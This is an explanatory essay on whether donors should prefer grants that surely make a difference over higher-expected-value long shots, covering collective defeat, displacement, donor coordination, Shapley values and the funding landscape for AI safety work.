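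The argument also holds if many of the other people have only a slight tendency to choose alike, because there are so many of them. Some may tend to make the opposite choice, but this does no harm if they are a minority. Wilkinson thinks they probably are, because most people we know of reason more or less as we do. People don't have to be sure that the universe is infinite, either. Wilkinson holds that even a 1 in 1,000 chance is enough, unless a person is so averse to risk that they would refuse such a chance of an infinite gain to avoid a finite loss.

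Wilkinson's assumption about the results of the choices seems less secure. The results don't have to be independent, but they must become less and less related as the people get further apart in space and time. This is plausible for rescues at sea but less so for long shots that rely on the same scientific theory, because a vaccine that fails for reasons of basic chemistry will fail on every planet. A donor considering such a grant could learn that infinitely many others had also chosen the long shot and still have to worry that all of them would fail.

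A donor can also reject the argument by accepting causal decision theory, or by denying that good done far away matters as much as good done nearby. Wilkinson adds that someone who finds it absurd to ignore risk could treat the argument as an objection to evidential decision theory.

Like Zhao's argument, this one applies to donors who care how much good gets done overall. Suppose Rio accepts evidential decision theory and is certain that Renzo will make the same choice. If Rio cares about the total, the choice is between 3 lives and 4, and Rio funds the long shot. If Rio cares only about Rio's own difference, Rio funds the safe grant, which still scores higher because Renzo's choice doesn't affect the size of that difference.

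### Reasons for keeping the preference

The arguments so far may persuade a donor who wants above all to do good. Others may want to keep the preference because they value something else.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that many donors want their lives to be meaningful. Someone who saves hundreds of children by paying for bednets has done something significant, while someone who gives the same money to prevent extinction will probably have made a sacrifice that changed nothing. Greaves and colleagues mention Bradley Monton, who argues for this reason that an altruist shouldn't maximise expected value when the chance of success is tiny.

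Greaves and colleagues reply that this defence may undermine itself. Most of these donors hoped to find meaning by being benevolent. Once they learn that the preference conflicts with benevolence, they can hardly think that it makes their lives more meaningful than real benevolence would. Greaves and colleagues contrast these donors with Jim, a traveller in an example by Bernard Williams, who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Many philosophers think Jim has a strong moral reason not to shoot, even if he should shoot in the end. But Jim isn't reluctant to shoot as a way of being benevolent, whereas donors often adopt their preference for that reason.

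This reply is convincing for the donors it describes, but it doesn't apply to someone who openly wants an achievement of their own and is willing to do a little less good to have one. That preference is coherent. People make similar choices when they volunteer for work they enjoy instead of working overtime and donating their pay. But a donor who chooses this way should recognize that the extra certainty is a benefit to themselves, and that it leaves the people the other grant would have helped worse off.

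The preference is also hard to find attractive when the benefits are one's own. Greaves and colleagues point out that nobody would hope for a severe illness rather than a mild one just to gain more years from treatment. The same comparison works for "Swap and sweeten". Suppose a patient has 10 years left to live if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Treatment A adds 10 years either way, so the patient lives for 20 years or 10. Treatment B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 years on tails, so the patient lives for 10 years or slightly more than 20. It would be strange to choose A just to be sure that the treatment made a difference. People who receive help have the same reason to care about how their lives go, and not about how much of the improvement came from a particular donor.

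Another defence treats the preference as a rule of thumb. Donors can often estimate what a grant will add, but they have little idea how good the world as a whole will be. They might therefore do more good by looking for grants that will probably help and avoiding ones that might do harm. Parents do something similar when they focus on their own children, whose needs they understand best.

Ignorance about the world is a good reason to estimate differences, but not to be risk averse about them. A donor who knows nothing about the rest of the world can still rank grants by expected difference, which gives the same order as ranking them by the expected goodness of the world. As the discussion of the long run showed, great uncertainty about the world can also strengthen the case for the grant with the higher average. So the rule of thumb may be worst when a donor knows little about the world,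 although that ignorance was supposed to justify it.

A better practical reason for playing safe is that donors may stop giving if they see no results. Suppose a safe grant does 1 unit of good a year, and a long shot does 1.5 on average but has only a 1 per cent chance of success. A donor would give for 40 years if they saw results, but would stop after five years without any. Safe grants would do 40 units of good. Long shots would do only about 10 on average, even if one success in the first five years were enough to keep the donor giving for the full 40. This donor should play safe because doing so maximises expected value given their psychology, but they should switch to long shots if they find another way to stay motivated.

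Some people think it matters morally whether someone actually causes a good result. If two people drive home drunk and only one hits a child, many would blame that driver more, although both took the same risk. Similarly, they may give more credit to a donor whose grant succeeds than to one whose equally promising grant fails. On this view, a donor who picks B in "Swap and sweeten" deserves no credit for the good outcome on heads, because it would have happened anyway.

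As the example of Jacinta at the pond shows, it can't always be good to be the cause oneself. Perhaps it matters only that someone makes a difference, whoever it is. Making a difference would then be part of the good that all donors share, and its value might justify Rio and Renzo's choice if it were large enough. Suppose each donor who makes a difference adds *v* lives' worth of value to the outcome. Two safe grants are then worth 3 + 2*v*, because both donors make a difference, and two long shots are worth 4 + *v*, because only one does. The safe grants are better only if *v* is more than 1, so this defence requires that having one more donor make a difference is worth more than a human life. The defence is more plausible when the safe grants do almost as much good as the long shots. If each safe grant did 1.99 lives' worth of good instead of 1.5, *v* would only have to be more than one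 fiftieth of a life.

Finally, it may be good in itself for things to get better. Many people think a life that starts badly and ends well is better than one that does the reverse, even if both contain the same total happiness. If improvement has value of its own, a donor might want to make sure of bringing some about.

But the difference a donor makes is a comparison between two possible futures, not an improvement over time. A donor who prevents a catastrophe may make an enormous difference while the world stays just as it was. An improvement also matters equally whichever donor is responsible for it. If Rio and Renzo want to be sure that the world improves, they should fund the two long shots, which together are certain to improve it by 4 lives instead of 3.

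### Testing the repaired versions

A donor could also keep the preference but change how they measure the difference they make. *Better difference-making views* proposes several versions of the preference meant to avoid the faults that the usual version has for a single donor. It doesn't test them on cases with several donors, but the numbers for Rio and Renzo allow such a test.

One proposal is an S-shaped scale, such as the arctangent function, which flattens for large losses as well as for large gains. This solves the problem of the donor who won't act for fear of causing a tornado, because an equal chance of causing or preventing one now scores zero, so any small extra benefit makes acting worthwhile.

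The S-shaped scale doesn't help with "Swap and sweeten", though. If we apply the arctangent directly to the numbers in that example, A scores 1.47. B can never score more than 0.79, however large *x* is, because the arctangent never exceeds 1.57 and B makes a difference only half the time. Rio and Renzo do no better, because neither grant makes a negative difference, and each extra unit of positive difference still adds less to the score than the one before.

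Another proposal, mentioned earlier, is to sort the outcomes of each option and of doing nothing from worst to best before subtracting. This repairs "Swap and sweeten". Sorted this way, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 20 + *x*. The differences are 10 and 10 for A, and 10 and 10 + *x* for B, so the donor prefers B.

Now suppose Renzo has funded the long shot and Rio sorts the outcomes. If Rio does nothing, the total is 0 or 4. If Rio adds the safe grant, the total is 1.5 or 5.5, so the differences are 1.5 and 1.5. If Rio adds the other long shot, the total is 4 either way, so the differences are 4 and 0. On the square-root scale, the safe grant still scores higher, at 1.22 against 1. Sorting doesn't change the differences if Renzo funds the safe grant or does nothing. Rio and Renzo therefore both fund safe grants, as before.

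The essay also suggests measuring the difference in both directions. The donor scores the option relative to doing nothing, scores doing nothing relative to the option, and subtracts the second score from the first. The result depends heavily on the curve used for scoring. The table uses 1 − *e*⁻ᵈ, where *d* is the difference in lives. This is a common risk-averse curve that also works for negative differences.

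| How the donor measures the difference | Safe grant | Long shot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1.22 | 1.00 | Safe grant |
| S-shaped scale (arctangent) | 0.98 | 0.66 | Safe grant |
| Sorted outcomes, then square root | 1.22 | 1.00 | Safe grant |
| Both directions, with 1 − *e*⁻ᵈ | 4.26 | 27.29 | Long shot |

The last method leads Rio and Renzo to the better result, but only because it makes them eager for risk. Donors who use it would prefer the long shot to any safe grant worth less than about 3.3 lives. If each safe grant did 3 lives' worth of good, both donors would still fund long shots and save 4 lives in total, although two safe grants would certainly have done 6 lives' worth of good. This is strong collective defeat again, with the roles of the two grants reversed.

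Greaves and colleagues mention a more radical change, which is to stop using doing nothing as the baseline and compare the available options directly with each other. They say that this would avoid the problems they discuss, although it doesn't seem to be what people mean by making a difference. They also say that it would lead to circular preferences, without giving an example. Here is one, with three equally likely cases:

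| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Option C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a donor takes the square root of each gain and each loss. Compared with A, B gains 1 in two cases and loses 2 in the third. The square roots of the gains add up to 2 and the square root of the loss is about 1.41, so the donor prefers B to A. For the same reason, they prefer C to B and A to C.

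The example also suggests that direct comparison doesn't fully solve the original problems. If we add 0.1 to each of A's results, A stochastically dominates B, but the donor still prefers B. Direct comparison works in the Rio and Renzo example and in "Swap and sweeten" because both depend on a fair coin.

The preference can also lead a group to do less good. Suppose three donors can each fund either a safe grant that does 1 unit of good or a different long shot that does 4 if it succeeds, and exactly one of the three long shots will succeed. For a donor who compares the two grants directly, the long shot does 3 units more good in one case and 1 unit less in the other two. The gain scores 1.73 and the losses together score 2, so all three donors choose the safe grant. They do 3 units of good in total, when the long shots would have done 4 for certain.

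### Whose difference should count

All these repairs change how donors measure the difference they each make. Donors could instead be risk averse about what they achieve together, which would lead Rio and Renzo to fund the two long shots. If there is a second group, it becomes more important to explain why the first should include only Rio and Renzo.

Suppose Rio and Renzo can now both fund long shots that succeed on heads, while another pair of donors can fund long shots that succeed on tails. The safe grants still do 1.5 lives' worth of good each. Each pair cares about the square root of the good it does. On average, two safe grants score 1.73 for a pair, two long shots score 1.41, and one of each scores 1.78, so each pair funds one of each. The four donors together then do 7 lives' worth of good however the coin lands, whereas they would have done 8 if all four had funded long shots.

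If each of the four donors had cared only about their own difference, they would all have played safe and done 6 lives' worth of good. Caring about the pair therefore recovers half the loss, and caring about all four would recover the rest. But the same kind of loss could occur between this group of four and another group, as long as someone outside the group makes grants that could succeed when the group's grants fail.

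A donor may also belong to several groups. Rio might have a partner, a circle of friends who give together and a profession with its own charities. In this example, Rio's pair should fund one long shot, while the group of four should fund only long shots. The wish to make a difference doesn't determine which group Rio should choose for, or whether to consider this year's gift or a lifetime of giving.

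Donors can have reasons to care especially about one group. Members of a religious congregation or a political movement may want it to have achieved something, just as a single donor may want their own life to be meaningful. Such reasons explain why a donor would draw the boundary around that group, but they also make the preference partial in a way that most donors to distant strangers don't intend. The people the grants help have no reason to care which congregation paid for them.

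Including everyone removes collective defeat. Greaves and colleagues expected it to bring donors back to ordinary concern for how well the world goes, but it doesn't do that on its own, because the donors still subtract what would have happened if nobody had given. If all the donors in the world faced "Swap and sweeten" as a single group, they would still choose A to be certain that humanity had made a difference, although B gives the world better prospects. To avoid this, they would also have to stop subtracting the baseline. They could then still be risk averse, but only about how good the world turns out to be.

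## Working out what other funders will do

In the examples so far, the baseline was easy to subtract because Renzo's grant didn't depend on Rio's, but real funders respond to one another. If a donor buys bednets for a district, the government may spend the money it had set aside for nets on something else. The district would have had nets anyway, so the difference the donor makes is then whatever the government does with the money it saves. This is *displacement*, which people in philanthropy often call "funging", from "fungible".

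To allow for displacement, a donor has to estimate how likely it is that somebody else would have paid, and how much good the freed money will do. Suppose the grant does *V* units of good, another funder would have paid for it with probability *q*, and that funder's money will otherwise do *W* units of good. The expected difference is then

(1 − *q*)*V* + *qW*

If *q* is 1, the donor makes a difference of *W*, even though the donor's own money bought nets that saved lives.

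### GiveWell's estimates

GiveWell, a group that researches global health charities and directs money to the most cost-effective ones, makes this kind of estimate for its grants. Its paper *The fungibility question* reports estimates for a programme that gives children drugs to prevent malaria. In Sokoto State, Nigeria, GiveWell estimated a 20 per cent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, would pay for the programme if GiveWell didn't. In Togo, it estimated a 65 per cent chance. It also estimated that the Global Fund's money would do about 14 per cent as much good if spent on something else.

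If that 14 per cent holds for both funders, a dollar in Sokoto makes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14, or 83 per cent, of the difference it would make if nobody else would pay. In Togo it makes 44 per cent. In Sokoto, GiveWell rated the programme about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and in Togo about 11 times. Without displacement, the figures would have been roughly 36 and 25, so displacement accounts for much of the gap between the two places.

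A gift can also draw in other people's money, which GiveWell calls "leverage". GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills, which leads the government to spend another $5,000 on distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have spent its money on something that saved 250. GiveWell has handled such cases in three ways over the years:

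- In 2011 it counted everyone's costs equally, which gives $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 a life.
- From 2014 to 2016 it discounted the government's costs, in this case by half, which gives $7.50 a life.
- Since 2017 it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the 250 lives that the government would have saved. That gives $5,000 for 750 lives, or $6.67 a life.

Only the last method measures the difference the charity makes. Compared with counting all costs equally, it made the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative look twice as cost-effective, because governments and drug companies were paying about 60 per cent of the cost of its programmes and would mostly have spent the money on less valuable things. It made the Against Malaria Foundation look a fifth less cost-effective, because other funders might have paid for some of its nets. These are the two charities on Mustafa's shortlist.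 If he had counted all costs equally and found the malaria charity slightly better, these adjustments would reverse his ranking.

Displaced money can still do a lot of good, as GiveWell's largest grant shows. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes a $276 million grant that will buy 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects people to receive only about 46 million more nets as a result, because the Global Fund would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend the same amount on delivery alone. The grant therefore costs $3 per net bought but $6 per extra net received. GiveWell still expects it to prevent about 67,000 deaths.

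The people a gift is meant to help can also replace it themselves, without another funder. GiveWell used to assume that 5 to 10 per cent of children would have a net without its campaigns. It now thinks that 25 to 30 per cent would sleep under one, which lowers the estimated cost-effectiveness of net campaigns by 20 to 25 per cent (GiveWell, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*).

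### How good the estimates are

The least certain number is usually *q*. When a reader asked where figures like 20 and 65 per cent came from, a GiveWell staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". The guesses vary widely. GiveWell put the chance at 5 per cent for a net campaign in the Congolese province of Ituri, while its 2018 figures implied about 60 per cent for bednets in general.

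The best evidence probably comes from grants that a funder considered but turned down. GiveWell looked at net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded, and found that other funders had paid for some of them. GiveWell has since said it wants to study more of these "close calls", but by December 2025 it had made little progress. It gave itself 5 out of 10 for its work on how its grants affect other funders. It had paid for an outside review but postponed most of the other work because cuts to US aid were changing what other funders would do.

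Those cuts made mistakes more likely. A GiveWell researcher described a substantial risk of either missing urgent gaps or filling ones that another funder would eventually have filled. One response was to make some grants recoverable. If US funding resumes before a campaign starts, the organisation running it returns any unspent money. This reduces the harm from a bad estimate of *q*.

Other funders may also respond years later. GiveWell will provide about two thirds of the money for nets in this round of Congolese campaigns, and warns that its dominance could lead others to commit less now or in future rounds. An estimate of who would have paid for this year's nets leaves out that later loss, as well as the possible gain if a government sees a programme work and takes it over.

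### The standoff between donors

Estimating *q* is even harder when the other funder is trying to work out what the donor will do. In *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will fill it, they will give their money to something else. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give first. Karnofsky would like them to be honest with each other and each pay half.

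In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson pointed out that this assumes each donor trusts their own judgement more than the other's. If Alice and Bob agreed on the next best charity, they wouldn't mind who funded which one. The standoff is therefore mainly a problem for donors whose second choices differ, whatever they think about risk.

GiveWell faced the same problem with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2014, Good Ventures was giving slightly more to GiveWell's recommended charities than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until January and filled whatever gaps remained, a donor's gift to one charity would only have freed Good Ventures' money for the others, and small donors would have had a reason to wait too. So Good Ventures announced its grants before the December giving season.

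A larger donor then privately told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. GiveWell thought the charity could use $6.3 million in total, while the donor wanted it to get closer to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had responded by recommending $1 million less, the charity would have ended up with $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, the charity would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor settled on $6.8 million, so half the gift was additional and half displaced other money. In *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma" – part II*, GiveWell offered similar terms to any donor who disagreed with its targets.

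GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies that a large funder might follow. An extra dollar from a small donor has a different effect under each. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016) records a discussion of these policies, and of a compromise, between Ali, an economist, and Karnofsky.

| What the large funder does | What an extra $1 from a small donor adds to the charity's budget |
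|---|---|
| Waits, then fills whatever gap remains | Nothing, unless small donors fill the whole gap |
| Matches small gifts dollar for dollar | $2 |
| Commits to a fixed share of the gap in advance | $1 |
| Commits to half the gap, then fills half of what remains | $0.50 |

Good Ventures chose the fixed share in 2015. It paid for all of the most valuable opportunities and aimed to cover half of the total for good ones. Ali thought this defensible, because the large funder moves first and small donors can see how much is left for them. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected that Good Ventures was treating small donors as opponents before they had done anything to deserve it, and that a fair share for such a large foundation was probably above 80 per cent. Karnofsky replied, in a passage quoted in *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, that GiveWell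 expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures always filled the gaps.

A fixed share doesn't fully prevent displacement either. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that an unfilled gap may carry over to the next year. Suppose the gap keeps carrying over, the large funder always pays half of the current gap, and nothing else changes. A small donor who gives $10 this year makes next year's gap $10 smaller, so the large funder gives $5 less next year and $2.50 less the year after. Only $2.50 of the original $10 is then additional.

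In 2016, Good Ventures stopped using this rule to set its giving to GiveWell's charities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, regretted spending so much time on coordination, and thought it more important to ask how much good the foundation's money could do if saved for later. As a rough illustration, Karnofsky imagined four independent developments, each with a 10 per cent chance of revealing a use for the money that was five times as good as GiveWell's charities. The chance of at least one is 34 per cent, so even if the saved money did nothing otherwise, it would do 1.7 times as much good on average as a gift made now. On those figures, a small donor whose gift displaced Good Ventures' money would do more good on average than one whose gift displaced no other funding.

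### When displacement changes a cautious donor's choice

Displacement matters in another way to donors who are risk averse about the difference they make themselves. A grant with a predictable outcome is a safe choice for them only if their money is needed. If there is a good chance that somebody else would have paid, the people the grant helps may be certain to benefit, but it is uncertain whether the donor made any difference.

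Suppose a safe grant does 1 unit of good, and another funder would have funded it with probability *q*. A long shot has a 2 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, and a 10 per cent chance that another funder would have funded it, regardless of whether it would succeed. The donor values the difference they make at its square root.

Suppose first that displaced money does nothing useful. The safe grant makes a difference of 1 with probability 1 − *q*, so it scores 1 − *q*. The long shot makes a difference of 100 with probability 0.9 × 0.02, so it scores 0.018 × 10, or 0.18. The donor switches to the long shot once *q* exceeds 0.82.

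Now suppose that displaced money always buys 0.8 units of good somewhere else. When *q* is 0.9, the safe grant has a 10% chance of making a difference of 1 unit and a 90% chance of making a difference of 0.8 units. It scores 0.1 + 0.9 × √0.8, or about 0.90. The long shot scores 0.18 + 0.1 × √0.8, or about 0.27.

| Chance that another funder would pay for the safe grant | Safe grant's score if displaced money does nothing | Safe grant's score if it buys a sure 0.8 |
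|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| *Long shot, for comparison* | *0.18* | *0.27* |

In the first case, a high enough *q* corrects the donor's preference, so the donor chooses the grant with the higher average. In the second, the donor would still choose the safe grant even if another funder were certain to pay for it.

Even a small benefit from displaced money is enough to produce the second result. In this example, the donor never switches if displaced money buys a sure 0.04 or more, which is 4 per cent of what the safe grant does. GiveWell's estimates for displaced malaria funding are both higher, at 14 per cent for the Global Fund and 5 per cent for governments. Displacement will therefore seldom correct the preference by itself, unless the other funder would waste the money or the donor is much less risk averse than in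 this example.

Displacement can also increase how much good a donor gives up, on average, by acting on this preference. When displaced money does nothing, the long shot makes an average difference of 1.8 whatever *q* is, while the safe grant's average falls from 1 towards 0 as *q* rises. Just below the switching point, the donor still chooses the safe grant, though its average is only about 0.18.

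The loss is much smaller if the other funder is willing to take risks. Suppose displaced money goes to another long shot with a 2 per cent chance of doing 100 units. If *q* is 0.9, the safe grant's average difference is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2, or 1.9, against 2.0 for the long shot. The donor still prefers the safe grant, by 0.28 to 0.20, but nine times in ten choosing it funds a long shot through someone else. One should therefore find out where the other funder's money would go before worrying about a cautious donor's choice.

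### A prisoner's dilemma between donors

Even if two donors don't respond to each other, one's gift can reduce the difference the other makes, because returns often fall as more money arrives. The first bednets go to the places with the most malaria, and later ones go to places with less. Falling returns can leave donors with a result that is worse than an alternative by every donor's own standards, which didn't happen to Rio and Renzo.

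In this hypothetical example, two donors each choose between a safe grant for bednets and a long shot on a malaria vaccine. Each donor's long shot would back a different vaccine design. Exactly one of the two designs will work, and each is equally likely to be the one. A working vaccine does 4 units of good. The first safe grant adds 1.5 units and a second adds only 0.95. Because nets and vaccines protect some of the same children, a safe grant made alongside a long shot adds 1.5 units if the vaccine fails but 1.2 if it works, and a working vaccine adds 3.7 units instead of 4 when the other donor has bought nets.

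This table gives the total good done.

| | Other donor funds nets | Other donor funds a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Donor funds nets | 2.45 | 1.5 or 5.2 |
| Donor funds a vaccine | 1.5 or 5.2 | 4 |

The next one gives the donor's score, which is the average square root of the difference they make.

| | Other donor funds nets | Other donor funds a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Donor funds nets | 0.975 | 1.16 |
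| Donor funds a vaccine | 0.96 | 1.00 |

If the other donor funds nets, a donor scores √0.95, or 0.975, by also funding nets, and half of √3.7, or 0.96, by funding a vaccine. If the other donor funds a vaccine, a donor scores 1.16 by funding nets and 1 by funding a vaccine. Nets are the better choice either way, so both donors fund nets and each scores 0.975. Each would have scored 1 if both had funded vaccines.

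This is a prisoner's dilemma and also a case of strong collective defeat, because two vaccine grants are certain to do 4 units of good, while two grants for nets do only 2.45. Both donors would therefore sign an enforceable agreement to make the long-shot vaccine grants.

The dilemma arises only if the second grant for nets adds between 0.925 and 1 unit. If it added more, both donors would be content with nets. If it added less, a donor who expected the other to buy nets would fund a vaccine. The dilemma also depends on the overlap between nets and vaccines. Without that overlap, a vaccine grant would add 1 unit even if the other donor bought nets, and no value for the second nets grant would make nets the better choice while leaving both donors wishing they had funded vaccines. The example shows that such a dilemma is possible, but it isn't evidence that it is common.

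### Sharing the credit

In the bednet example, each donor counts a difference of 0.95 units, the good that would be lost if only that donor withdrew. But together they do 2.45 units of good, so 0.55 units appear in neither donor's count. In other cases, the differences add up to more than the good done. In GiveWell's pill example, the charity makes a difference of 750 lives, and the government makes a difference of 1,000 if nobody else could have distributed the pills. The two differences then add up to 1,750 lives, although the pills saved only 1,000.

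The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the total so that the shares always add up. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and record how much each adds on joining. A contributor's share is the average of what they add over every possible order. With two contributors, A's share is

½*v*(A) + ½[*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

where *v* is the good that a person or group would do without the others. In the pill example, the charity alone would save nobody, the government alone would save 250 people, and together they save 1,000. The charity's share is half of 0 plus half of 750, or 375 lives. The government's is 625.

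Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that donors should maximise their Shapley value instead of the difference they make. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus and would have done so without the other, so by that measure neither made a difference. The Shapley value gives each half the credit. Contributors also gain nothing by manoeuvring to go last, because the Shapley value averages what each one adds over every order in which they could have contributed.

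Sempere's main example has two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. Each donor makes a difference of 15 by funding the joint project, because it would fail if either donor pulled out, and a difference of 10 by funding a separate one. Sempere says that donors who maximise their own difference will therefore choose the joint project and do 15 units of good instead of 20. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one.

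Whether Alice and Bob end up funding the joint project depends on what each expects the other to do. If Bob is funding a separate project, Alice's $1,000 achieves nothing at the joint one, so she will fund a separate project too. A donor who maximises her expected difference goes wrong here only if she uses that difference to compare plans for both donors. When donors plan together, they should compare the total good each plan does, which is 20 for the separate projects and 15 for the joint one.

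Choosing the option with the highest Shapley value can do less good once others have committed. In another of Sempere's examples, twenty people can each do 10 units of good alone, or all work on a project that does 100 and needs all of them. Each person's Shapley value is 5 for the joint project and 10 for working alone, so they should all work alone and do 200 in total. But suppose nineteen have irrevocably joined the project. The last person's Shapley values are still 5 and 10, but if that person works alone, the project fails and the total is 10 instead of 100.

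For donors with difference-making risk aversion, judging a grant by its Shapley value instead of the difference it makes doesn't help in any of the examples above, and sometimes makes things worse. Rio and Renzo's grants don't interact, so each donor's Shapley value equals the difference they make, and both still fund the safe grants.

In the bednet example, two donors who fund nets now get half of 2.45 each, which scores 1.11, while two vaccine grants still score 1. Funding nets remains each donor's better choice whatever the other does, so the total is still 2.45. But the donors no longer wish they had both funded vaccines, so they would refuse an agreement to do so, even though it could have led to a better outcome.

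The Shapley value also removes the correction in the switching example. Suppose displaced money does nothing and another funder is certain to pay for the safe grant. The donor's gift then adds no good, but the Shapley value still gives the donor half the credit, which scores 0.71, compared with 0.19 for the long shot. So the donor will keep paying for a grant that would have gone ahead anyway.

A donor's share also depends on how we count the contributors. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million on vaccinating 3 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which bring in another 500,000. If the charity gets credit for the whole difference it makes, each extra vaccination costs it 20 cents. Its Shapley value credits it with half of the extra vaccinations, so the cost is 40 cents each. If we count the government as ten organisations, all of them necessary,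 the charity gets credit for one eleventh, and the cost rises to $2.20, though the reminders have the same effect.

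## Applying the test to AI safety funding

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing great harm, is a natural field to check for these losses, because much of the work has only a small chance of success and several large funders pay for it. The field includes *alignment* research, which is technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, along with policy work and the training of new researchers.

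### Who pays for the work

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its funding for technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

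*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the other main funders. Many of its figures are the compiler's estimates, and some money appears twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
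| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

On these figures, Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56 per cent in 2026. The top three together will provide about 90 per cent. Longview, which mainly advises rich donors, is growing fastest. Its total since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026.

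The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It expected to give out $34.92 million in its 2025 round, about 86 per cent of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Estimates for 2026 range from $20 million to $40 million. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. It used to give about $6 million a year, but it has published no grant reports since early 2024 and was looking for new leaders in April 2026.

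Governments also fund some of the research. The UK AI Security Institute set up a research fund called the Alignment Project, and OpenAI gave it $7.5 million in February 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 2026).

Much larger sums may be coming. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, held $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 but gave away only about $41 million that year, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, says the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. It plans to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research in later years. The safety of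 AI models is only one of four areas within AI resilience, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. These shares were worth about $113 billion at the company's IPO price, but the pledge is not binding and names no recipients or dates, as Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) points out. The company has also committed 5 per cent of its own shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) calculates that this would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion. But little of this money may reach independent AI safety groups. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company will keep its safety research in-house, and suggests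 that the fund might make large gifts to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in charitable assets (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, all causes together would receive nearly $40 billion a year.

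### Whether money is the limit

Established technical groups can attract several funders at once. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even when their aims are uncertain, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years.

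Other work has no funder because nobody is doing it yet. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lists projects Coefficient would like to see, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialist auditors and technology for verifying agreements about AI. To start one of these, a grantmaker has to plan the project, find a founder and help them set up, which takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money will usually go unspent for another year.

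The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. In a comment on the post, Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary recruits spend a month or two investigating groups like these, then recommend millions of dollars for them. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

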